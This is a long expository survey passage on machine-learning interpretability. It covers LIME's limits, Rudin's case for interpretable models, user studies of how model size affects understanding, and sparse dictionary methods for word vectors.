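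The list LIME produces can expose a bad model. One classifier of newsgroup messages about religion was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some may have noticed the snow only because they looked again.

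LIME's explanations are short because the analyst sets the number of words, *K*, often to ten, so a classifier that uses a thousand words gets an explanation as short as one that uses ten. To check whether LIME finds the words a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on classifiers that used at most ten features for any review. LIME found more than 90% of those features, but the test could not measure what it leaves out when a model uses many more.

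A linear list can also hide how the words work together. Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 if a message contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. If the four possible combinations count equally, the best linear fit is

output ≈ −0.25 + 0.5 × ("free" present) + 0.5 × ("prize" present)

Removing one word cuts the output from 1 to 0, where a reader would expect a drop of half a point. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist where a model is highly nonlinear, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process itself introduces uncertainty, since LIME learns from a sample of neighbouring inputs, and the list of weights does not show this uncertainty.

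### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use an interpretable model from the start. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the explanation agrees with it 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the reader doesn't know which. An explanation can also match the black box's predictions while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-offending, and found that race had an effect. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the journalists' model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

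Short models are also less prone to clerical errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. With three inputs, about 3% do.

Rudin's most disputed claim is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so, when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule, and proved that no other list did better on that measure. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is a weak test against modern machine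 learning. Better evidence comes from a 2018 credit-scoring contest, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well.

The claim does not extend to photographs or sound, where the choice of algorithm makes a large difference. A short list of pixels explains little about an image, so Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training examples. Text has a similar problem because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Even for tables, the integer programs are hard to solve, and choosing good constraints takes expertise that many organisations lack.

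Rudin used Breiman's Rashomon effect to explain why accurate short models should exist. If a large set of models fits the data almost equally well, the set probably contains a simple one. This conjecture is plausible and does not require the world to be simple. But when many models fit almost equally well, their fit gives little reason to believe the simple one over the others. Rudin accepts that the variables in a purely predictive model need not be causes. She even counts instability as an advantage, because an expert can choose whichever accurate model is easiest to read. Murdoch and colleagues, by contrast, advise against interpreting unstable coefficients.

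Later software makes it practical to examine many good models instead of one. *FasterRisk* (2022) produces a collection of accurate risk scores within minutes, and a doctor can choose among them. For decision trees, *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes the Rashomon set as every tree whose combined penalty for errors and size is within a fixed margin of the minimum, and offers a faster way to approximate it. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) also aim to compute such sets efficiently.

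These methods weaken the objection that good short models are too hard to find. They also let an analyst measure how much a variable matters across all the good trees, which is safer than relying on one tree. This measurement can still mislead, because a suppressor, such as age in the blood-pressure formula, could matter in every accurate model.

### More terms, easier to read

Some researchers doubted that size was the right measure of readability. In a 2014 position paper, the computer scientist Alex Freitas argued against measuring it by size alone, since counting a model's conditions ignores what they mean to the reader. He recommended that models also match known directions of effect, as the apnoea score does. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) questioned the assumption that simpler rules are more interpretable. They focused on plausibility, or how likely a user is to accept a rule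 as an explanation. A longer rule can be more plausible than a short one.

The total size of a model can also matter less than the part that applies to one person. Rudin describes a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The lender has to show a rejected applicant only the rule that applied. Molinaro and co-authors (2022) proposed judging decision trees by the average number of attributes needed to explain each case.

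*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gave the best-known example of a readable model with many terms. The work began with a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Sending them home because of this rule could have killed them.

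Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the researchers chose logistic regression because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. On one data set, logistic regression performed much worse, with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network. This counts against Rudin's claim, at least if the interpretable model must be a plain linear one.

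Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted an additive model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one measurement, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single measurements and ten for pairs. A doctor can read one graph at a time because each adds its own amount to the risk. The curve for age, for example, is flat until 50 and rises steeply from the late sixties. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

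The asthma graph immediately showed the false protective effect, and an expert could delete or redraw the graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

A method that kept only five or ten terms might have dropped asthma, which would have been much like deleting asthma's graph. But nobody would have been warned that the data reflected treatment as well as illness, and correlated variables such as lung disease could still have carried part of the pattern. SLIM's rule against coefficients with medically surprising signs would also have hidden asthma's apparent benefit. Short models do not always hide such problems, though, since the first warning in the 1990s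 came from a single rule.

Reading every curve becomes impractical as the number of terms grows. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms. They sorted the terms by how much each added to a patient's risk and printed the top six for three patients, but admitted that six "cannot tell the full story".

In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana pointed out that the pneumonia model is good for a health insurer as it is, because an insurer needs to know how many patients with asthma will die under the care they actually receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient with asthma needs to know what would happen without that care, which no curve or score fitted to these records can show by itself.

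## Experiments on whether people understand smaller models, 2011 to 2021

Researchers who designed lasso formulas, scoring systems and sparse components mostly judged for themselves whether the results were readable. In 2000, the computer scientist Michael Pazzani objected that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand (quoted in Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*). By 2019, several groups had varied a model's size and measured what people could do with it. People could generally work out a smaller model's output more easily, but other benefits appeared on some measures and not others.

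### Working out what the model will predict

In the largest of these studies, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people. They recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only two facts about each apartment:

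price = $350,000 × (bathrooms) + $1,000 × (square feet) − $260,000

By this formula, an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet costs $840,000. The other version kept these three numbers and added terms for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school.

The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The experimenters chose the apartments so that, with one exception, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups with a model could therefore come only from how the experimenters presented the model.

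After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they first guessed what the model would predict, which is a direct test of simulatability. People who could see the two-feature formula made the smallest errors, as the researchers had expected. People who could see all eight coefficients made the largest errors, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not registered this last comparison in advance, but another experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result.

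The apartment experiments compared two sizes of one formula, while Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of added length make a set of rules harder to use. Each rule set described the food preferences or medical treatments of an imaginary alien, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They worked out what the rules recommended, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation.

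The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of options in each rule's conclusion, and how often the relevant facts appeared. They also varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of facts that the rules use as a unit. In an invented example, a rule might say "if the alien is sneezing or hoarse, and also tired, give antibiotics". With an intermediate concept, the page might define "throat trouble" as sneezing or hoarseness, and the rule would say "if the alien has throat trouble and is tired, give antibiotics". The table shows the average number of seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

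| Change to the rule set | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more option in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Raising the number of intermediate concepts from one to five thus added more than 20 seconds, and raising the number of rules from two to ten added just under 10 seconds. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two versions, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Designers of algorithms for learning rule sets had often penalised overlap between rules, which is much the same as penalising repetition, so they had discouraged the kind of complexity that slowed people least.

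Lage and colleagues were surprised that participants answered more slowly when the rules used named concepts. In the food version, participants also rated these questions as harder. The names made each rule shorter and should have let readers hold one chunk in mind instead of several. The researchers suggested that the separate definitions made the page harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones. New names may also save no effort until the reader has learned them, and participants had little chance to do so because every question concerned a different alien. The psychologist Sidney Smith, by contrast, had practised his code for binary digits.

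Within the range tested, extra length slowed participants down, but none of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they probably dealt with harder rule sets by taking longer.

An earlier study, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), did find that people using larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the paper did not report whether the participants knew anything about the subject matter. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) put 98 questions to 69 respondents and also found that larger decision trees were harder to use.

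### Following the model and catching its mistakes

People can simulate a model well and still make poor use of its predictions. In the apartment experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the average participant, so people would have done better to copy it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-feature formula more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They found no significant difference, although they had planned a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $50,000. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were still more confident that it was right, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

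A third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5, while someone who adopts the model's figure gives it a weight of 1. Again, the short visible formula and the long hidden one influenced people about equally. People also gave the hidden model's predictions the same weight when the experimenters attributed them to a human expert.

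The researchers invented the last apartment in the test to make the model overestimate its price. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it gives a price of $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. Participants who had a model gave higher estimates than those without one. Among those with a model, participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who could not. The number of features made no significant difference. Showing the coefficients therefore hurt participants' estimates with both the short formula and the long one.

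The result was weaker for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and both versions of the model overpriced it by more than $450,000. People with no model estimated the price more accurately than people with one, but the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case people outside New York had been confused by its housing market, and the results were much the same. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the error.

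Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two explanations, information overload and anchoring. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself, so that they fail to notice the mismatch between bedrooms and bathrooms. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those with the two-feature formula had guessed the inflated figure fairly accurately, so they started from a higher number than those without coefficients, who had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, everyone started from their own first estimate of the price.

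The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction. It used only the two-feature formula, visible to some and hidden from others. About half of each group also saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The test included the apartment from the earlier experiments and an even odder one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula priced at $1,140,000.

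Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices than people who could not. The warning moved estimates further from the model's prices, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant for either apartment.

The fourth experiment shows that visible coefficients can do harm even when people aren't anchored on their own guess. This fits the overload account, but another possible explanation is that people question a model less when they can see how it arrives at a price. An explicit warning would counteract that too. If overload were the only cause, eight coefficients should also do more harm than two, but the first experiment found no significant difference.

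The coefficients did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the model's mistakes. They designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and they say that a hidden model would have made this much harder. They had time to ask where the formula might go wrong, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another. A short formula may therefore be more useful to someone who inspects it before anyone relies on it than to someone who consults it for each decision. For people who consult a model this way, the researchers proposed having them make their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the coefficients until they ask for them.

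Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which overly detailed explanations increased people's trust in the system but also made them rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered trust.

### Choosing the more believable rule

Several of the studies whose results favour longer models measured which model people said they preferred. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants 158 pairs of rules, usually a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. One short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, while its longer partner required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants marked which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

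The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on four subjects. The table gives the rank correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. A positive number means people favoured longer rules. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Correlation | After a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
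| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Film ratings | 32 | −0.01 | not reported |

People preferred longer rules for two of the topics and showed no significant preference for the others. The strongest result, for mushrooms, is based on only ten pairs of rules.

Some participants may have misread the longer rules. Each condition added with "and" narrows a rule, but a reader might think it makes the rule apply to more cases, because in ordinary English "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only friends and people who are only colleagues. In the second experiment, new participants first had to pass questions testing whether they recognised when two conditions could not both hold. The share who failed the entrance quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed,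 the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. These participants may have differed from the first group in other ways, but the result suggests that confusion about "and" accounted for at least some of the preference.

In a third experiment, each rule about films came with the number of films it covered and the percentage it got right. People now preferred rules with a higher percentage, but the number of films had no measurable effect on their preferences. In one pair, the short rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer one for 53% of 55 films. With only 55 films, a difference of one percentage point doesn't show that the longer rule is more accurate. Extra conditions often raise a rule's percentage while reducing the number of cases it covers, so a reader who looks only at the percentage will tend to favour the longer rule.

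Prior knowledge also seems to matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson had 100 students compare models fitted to two data sets. The students found larger models more comprehensible for data on labour agreements, a subject they probably knew something about, and smaller ones more comprehensible for data on prescribing contact lenses. Lage and colleagues cite the study as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, but this was true for only one of the two data sets. In 1993, Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. The experts preferred an explanation that listed the weight of every attribute and separated those that supported the conclusion from those that counted against it.

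These preferences are useful to a designer who needs doctors to accept a model. They are poor evidence that people understand the model, because people can choose the more convincing rule without applying it. They are even weaker evidence of whether the rule is true. Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which participants could not reliably judge a rule's validity and would have to rely on common sense. The same limitation applies to the ratings people later gave to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

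### Learning how a system works

To correct a system, a person needs a mental model of it, an idea of how it works that goes beyond single predictions. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how much explanation people need to form one. They built a music recommender that compared a person's favourite artists with the habits of about 200,000 listeners to find the 15 with the most similar tastes. It took new artists from those listeners' playlists and chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees.

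Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. The explanations varied in how much of the system they covered (completeness) and how truthfully they described it (soundness). The most complete explanation included a flow chart of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners. The least sound explanation replaced the 100 trees with a single tree that used one feature, such as loudness. This made it a very sparse explanation of a complicated model, much like a LIME explanation limited to one word.

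The researchers scored each participant's mental model from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones. Most people who received explanations of medium length and detail scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected those explanations to work best. Truthful but incomplete explanations also led to poor scores. Three of the four highest scores, including the best, 8.4, came from people who received the most complete and most truthful explanations.

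Participants who received one-feature explanations with a complete account of the rest of the system had the second-highest average score, but they also gave the three lowest ratings for trust. One of them could not understand why the explanations were always about loudness and never about energy or anything else. The participant was right to be suspicious, since the real recommender used many more features.

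Each group had only four or five people, so differences of this kind could easily arise by chance, and Kulesza and colleagues describe the study as qualitative. The scoring also favoured complete explanations, because participants who had seen the flow chart could get credit for repeating what it showed about how the recommender chose artists, while others had to infer it. Still, people who need to understand a whole system cannot learn about parts that the explanation leaves out.

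These results seem to conflict with the apartment experiments, where the longest visible formula was the hardest to simulate, but the extra material was different. In the apartment experiments, participants had to use six more coefficients for every prediction. In the music study, the flow chart described a separate part of the recommender, and participants did not have to calculate anything. Kulesza and colleagues did see a form of overload in people who received truthful but complicated accounts of the 100 trees. They spent much of their attention on those pages, looked at the flow chart less if they had one, and expressed more uncertainty about why the recommender had chosen a song.

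### The participants and the page

Most participants in the larger experiments were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the task. They suit a study of apartment prices, which many people have reason to think about, better than a study of rule sets for medical treatment. Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, excluding almost all the others for making mistakes in both sets of practice questions. Their results therefore describe people who are already comfortable with logical rules, and may understate how much a rule set's length hinders everyone else. Crowdworkers also have a reason to hurry, since finishing a fixed-payment task sooner raises their hourly pay.

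Experts might respond differently from laypeople. A doctor may cope with a longer rule than a layperson could, or may notice that a short rule leaves out something important, as Kononenko's medical experts did. A doctor might also spot an absurd prediction that a layperson would accept. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts, other kinds of model and other subject areas could all give different results. They also suggest that participants may not have followed the short formula more closely because they thought it too simple. Participants could see six facts about each apartment that the formula ignored, and they were not told that those facts would hardly improve its predictions.

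The layout of a model can matter as well as its size. Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with trees or written rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) tested layout more directly in a crowdsourced experiment. Some participants read rules with each feature always in the same position, so they could compare rules by looking down a column. Others read rules without this alignment. The experiment also compared conditions written in symbols with conditions drawn as small graphics.

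Alignment greatly reduced reading times, and graphics reduced them moderately. Neither reduced accuracy, so a designer can make rules faster to read without removing any. An experiment comparing a short model with a long one may therefore partly measure how well the experimenters laid out the long one.

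## Sparse dictionaries for word vectors and early language models, 2012 to 2021

Language software often represents a word as a word vector, a list of a few hundred numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The best-known methods for producing word vectors are word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014).

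The individual numbers in a word vector rarely mean anything to a reader. In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) gave the example of "pear", whose nearest neighbours in one set of vectors were "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon". The vector as a whole therefore captured much of the word's meaning, but the top words on its strongest dimension included "action", "records" and "government". Similarity between words depends on the angles between their vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every angle unchanged, so a set of vectors can work very well for finding similar words even if its axes mean nothing.

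Olshausen and Field's sparsity penalty had found interpretable axes for photographs, and in the 2010s several groups tried the same approach on word vectors. Unlike photographs, word vectors are the output of another program, so a dictionary entry learned from them can describe the vectors accurately and still be wrong about the language if the vectors themselves are wrong.

### Finding the odd word out

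These groups also had a test of readability, which the designers of the lasso and sparse coding had lacked. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised it for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). Topic models describe an article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of weighted words. In the word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, in random order, and tries to pick the intruder. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just by its rarity.

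When asked which word doesn't belong among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people pick "apple", the word added from outside the topic. If six out of eight people do, the topic scores 75%, compared with about 17% for guessing. With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people can only guess. One topic from New York Times articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven out of eight people chose "taxis" instead of the added word, so the topic got a very low score.

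Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. The one that usually predicted unseen articles best had the topics that people found least coherent. The test may explain part of this result, because it asked people to spot an intruder, a word taken from another topic. That model allows topics to be correlated, and an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot.

They also devised a test in which a person reads the beginning of an article and picks which of four topics doesn't belong to it. This test checks the code for one input, while word intrusion checks one dictionary entry. The main studies of sparse word vectors adopted only word intrusion.

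### Non-negative codes and longer codes

Murphy and colleagues based their method on how people describe things. When psychologists ask people to list the properties of an object, the combined lists typically have 10 to 20 items, and objects of different kinds share few of them. Storing negative facts, such as that dogs have no wheels, would be wasteful. A word's code should therefore have few nonzero weights, all of them positive. In the notation used for images, with *x* now a word's vector, their method, non-negative sparse embedding, chooses the dictionary and codes to

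minimise Σ (‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ), with every *z*ⱼ ≥ 0

where the outer sum runs over words and no dictionary entry may be longer than 1. Each entry supplies one dimension of the new code. With 1,000 entries, the code for "pear" gave a weight of 0.84 to an entry whose top words were fruits, 0.25 to another fruit entry, and 0.10 to one for trees. The code for "motorbike" included cycling, leisure vehicles and car dealers, but also an entry topped by "attorney" and "malpractice", presumably because people write about motorbike accidents.

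Requiring positive weights also gives each dimension only one end to interpret. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) tested both ends of dimensions from a rival method, independent component analysis, by having the language model GPT-3.5 pick out the intruder words. Usually only one end was interpretable.

Murphy and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk for the intrusion test. One set was "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet", with "quickly" as the intruder. With 300 dimensions, people found the intruder for 92% of the sparse dimensions and 46% of the dense ones. With 1,000 dimensions, they found it for 86% of the sparse dimensions and 28% of the dense ones.

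At their best, the sparse and dense vectors were about equally good at predicting which words people consider similar and people's brain activity as they thought about words. But on the similarity tests, the dense vectors did best with 200 to 300 dimensions, while the sparse ones needed at least 1,000, so a reader had to learn several times as many dimensions.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from four existing sets of word vectors and used dictionaries with 10 to 20 times as many entries as the vectors had dimensions. Their objective combined the same squared error and L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty on the dictionary, and their main version allowed negative weights. For GloVe, they expanded 300 dimensions to 3,000, with 91% of the weights at zero. That left about 270 nonzero weights per word, nearly as many as in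 the original vector.

Three judges found 71% of the intruders for the sparse vectors and 57% for the dense ones. The sparse vectors also improved the average score on a set of language tasks by 4.2 points. But classifiers using them had many more inputs, and for GloVe the average score rose with the size of the dictionary up to 3,000 entries. Sparsity may therefore account for only part of the gain. In another version, the researchers made the weights non-negative and replaced every nonzero weight with 1, which raised the average by a further 0.6 points. For these tasks, the vectors were about as useful without the sizes of the weights.

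### SPINE replaces the search with a network

Sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem to find the code for each word. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, instead trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to calculate the code in one step:

*z* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*) and *x* ≈ *Dz* + *c*

The function *f* sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* are learned parameters. The input vectors had 300 dimensions, and the code had 1,000 units.

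SPINE adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first applies when a unit's average value over all the words exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty without being sparse by having a value of 0.15 for every word, so the second penalty sums *z*(1 − *z*) over every value *z*. A value of 0.15 adds 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 to the sum, whereas values of 0 and 1 add nothing. A unit with an average of 0.15 therefore minimizes the second penalty when its value is 1 for 15% of the words and 0 for the rest. With this target, the average word can still have about 150 active units.

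The table compares the three methods on the intrusion test.

| Method | Entries | Dense vectors | Sparse vectors | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative sparse embedding | 300 | 46% | 92% | 17% |
| Non-negative sparse embedding | 1,000 | 28% | 86% | 17% |
| Sparse overcomplete vectors | 500 to 3,000 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| SPINE, from GloVe | 1,000 | 23% | 68% | 20% |
| SPINE, from word2vec | 1,000 | 26% | 75% | 20% |

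In every experiment, people found the sparse dimensions more coherent, but the scores cannot be used to rank the methods. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 highest-variance dimensions in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random. When Subramanian and colleagues ran the 2015 method of Faruqui and colleagues with 1,000 entries, it scored only 28% on GloVe and 42% on word2vec. SPINE had an advantage on this test because Subramanian and colleagues had chosen its settings with an automatic measure of topic coherence that correlates with human judgments, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity.

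More readable dimensions were sometimes less useful. When both methods started from word2vec, the 2015 method did better than SPINE on five of seven language tasks, despite having a much lower intrusion score. Giving SPINE 2,000 or more units made its dimensions more coherent but severely hurt its task performance. With one dimension per word, the extreme case, each dimension would be perfectly clear, but the code would contain no information about which words are alike.

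### What the top words leave out

In Murphy and colleagues' 1,000-dimension model, each dimension was active for about 1,800 words on average, but the intrusion test showed people only five of those words. It did not measure whether the rest belonged to the same topic, to several topics or to none. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts the test to sparse autoencoders and samples examples from both strong and weak activations.

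The choice of intruder also affects the difficulty. A person could pick "quickly" from among the rooms and fittings because it is an adverb, without noticing that the other words are about houses. People can also find an intruder without being able to say what the other words have in common. One sparse dimension had the top words "nosy", "averse", "leery", "unsympathetic" and "snotty". A city's name would look out of place among them, but it is hard to say what the dimension represents. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that the test gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each dimension and doesn't measure how interpretable it is.

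A code can be hard to read even when every dictionary entry is named in advance. *Word Equations* (2020) built its dictionary from ordinary words and grammatical labels. Its code for "reefs" begins sensibly with 0.68 × "islands" but has more than 20 terms, including −0.025 × "demon" and −0.0041 × "witches".

The test also does not show how another system uses a dimension. Subramanian and colleagues wanted readable dimensions partly so that people could explain a classifier's predictions from the dimensions with the largest weights. But a classifier might use a dimension about hospitals to cancel unwanted variation in another dimension, as the heartbeat channel did in Haufe and colleagues' example. A reader would then misunderstand the dimension's role even though its top words were coherent.

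The test nevertheless remained popular. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the "de facto" evaluation of interpretability. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a model of molecular structure, using four genuine examples and one intruder, and 61 of 141 dictionary entries scored significantly above chance.

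### Words with several meanings

A word such as "tie" has only one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. For two senses that occur *f*₁ and *f*₂ times,

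*v* ≈ (*f*₁ *v*₁ + *f*₂ *v*₂)/(*f*₁ + *f*₂)

If "tie" meant clothing 300 times and a drawn match 100 times, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. Arora and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model of text, in which each passage has a topic vector and words are more likely to appear if their vectors point in a similar direction to it.

To test this on words with known senses, they picked random pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up one, and trained new vectors. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. This is good evidence that senses add up in word vectors, but unlike the experimenters, someone reading real vectors doesn't know the senses in advance.

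The vector for "tie" can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. To find vectors that correspond to the word's senses, Arora and colleagues required words to share a dictionary, so that the entry for the clothing sense of "tie" would also help to reconstruct "shoe" and "jacket". They used the K-SVD algorithm to learn about 2,000 entries and represented each word with at most five of them. Different random starts gave largely similar dictionaries, which is some evidence that the results are stable. They discarded about 100 entries that seemed meaningless.

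The five entries for "tie" had these nearest words:

- "trousers", "blouse", "waistcoat"
- "season", "teams", "winning"
- "scoreline", "goalless", "equaliser"
- "wires", "cables", "wiring"
- "operatic", "soprano", "mezzo"

Two of the entries are about sport, and the opera entry is a mistake. Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two entries for a word are often wrong. Allowing more entries per word captured more senses but also added many entries that matched no sense of the word.

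They also tested the method with a "police lineup," in which an algorithm or a person was given 20 senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick the ones belonging to a given word. When the algorithm chose four senses, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as graduate students who were not native English speakers. The people did not use the dictionary, while the algorithm used both the dictionary and the original word vector, because 2,000 entries were too few to separate all the senses. The algorithm's score therefore does not measure the dictionary alone.

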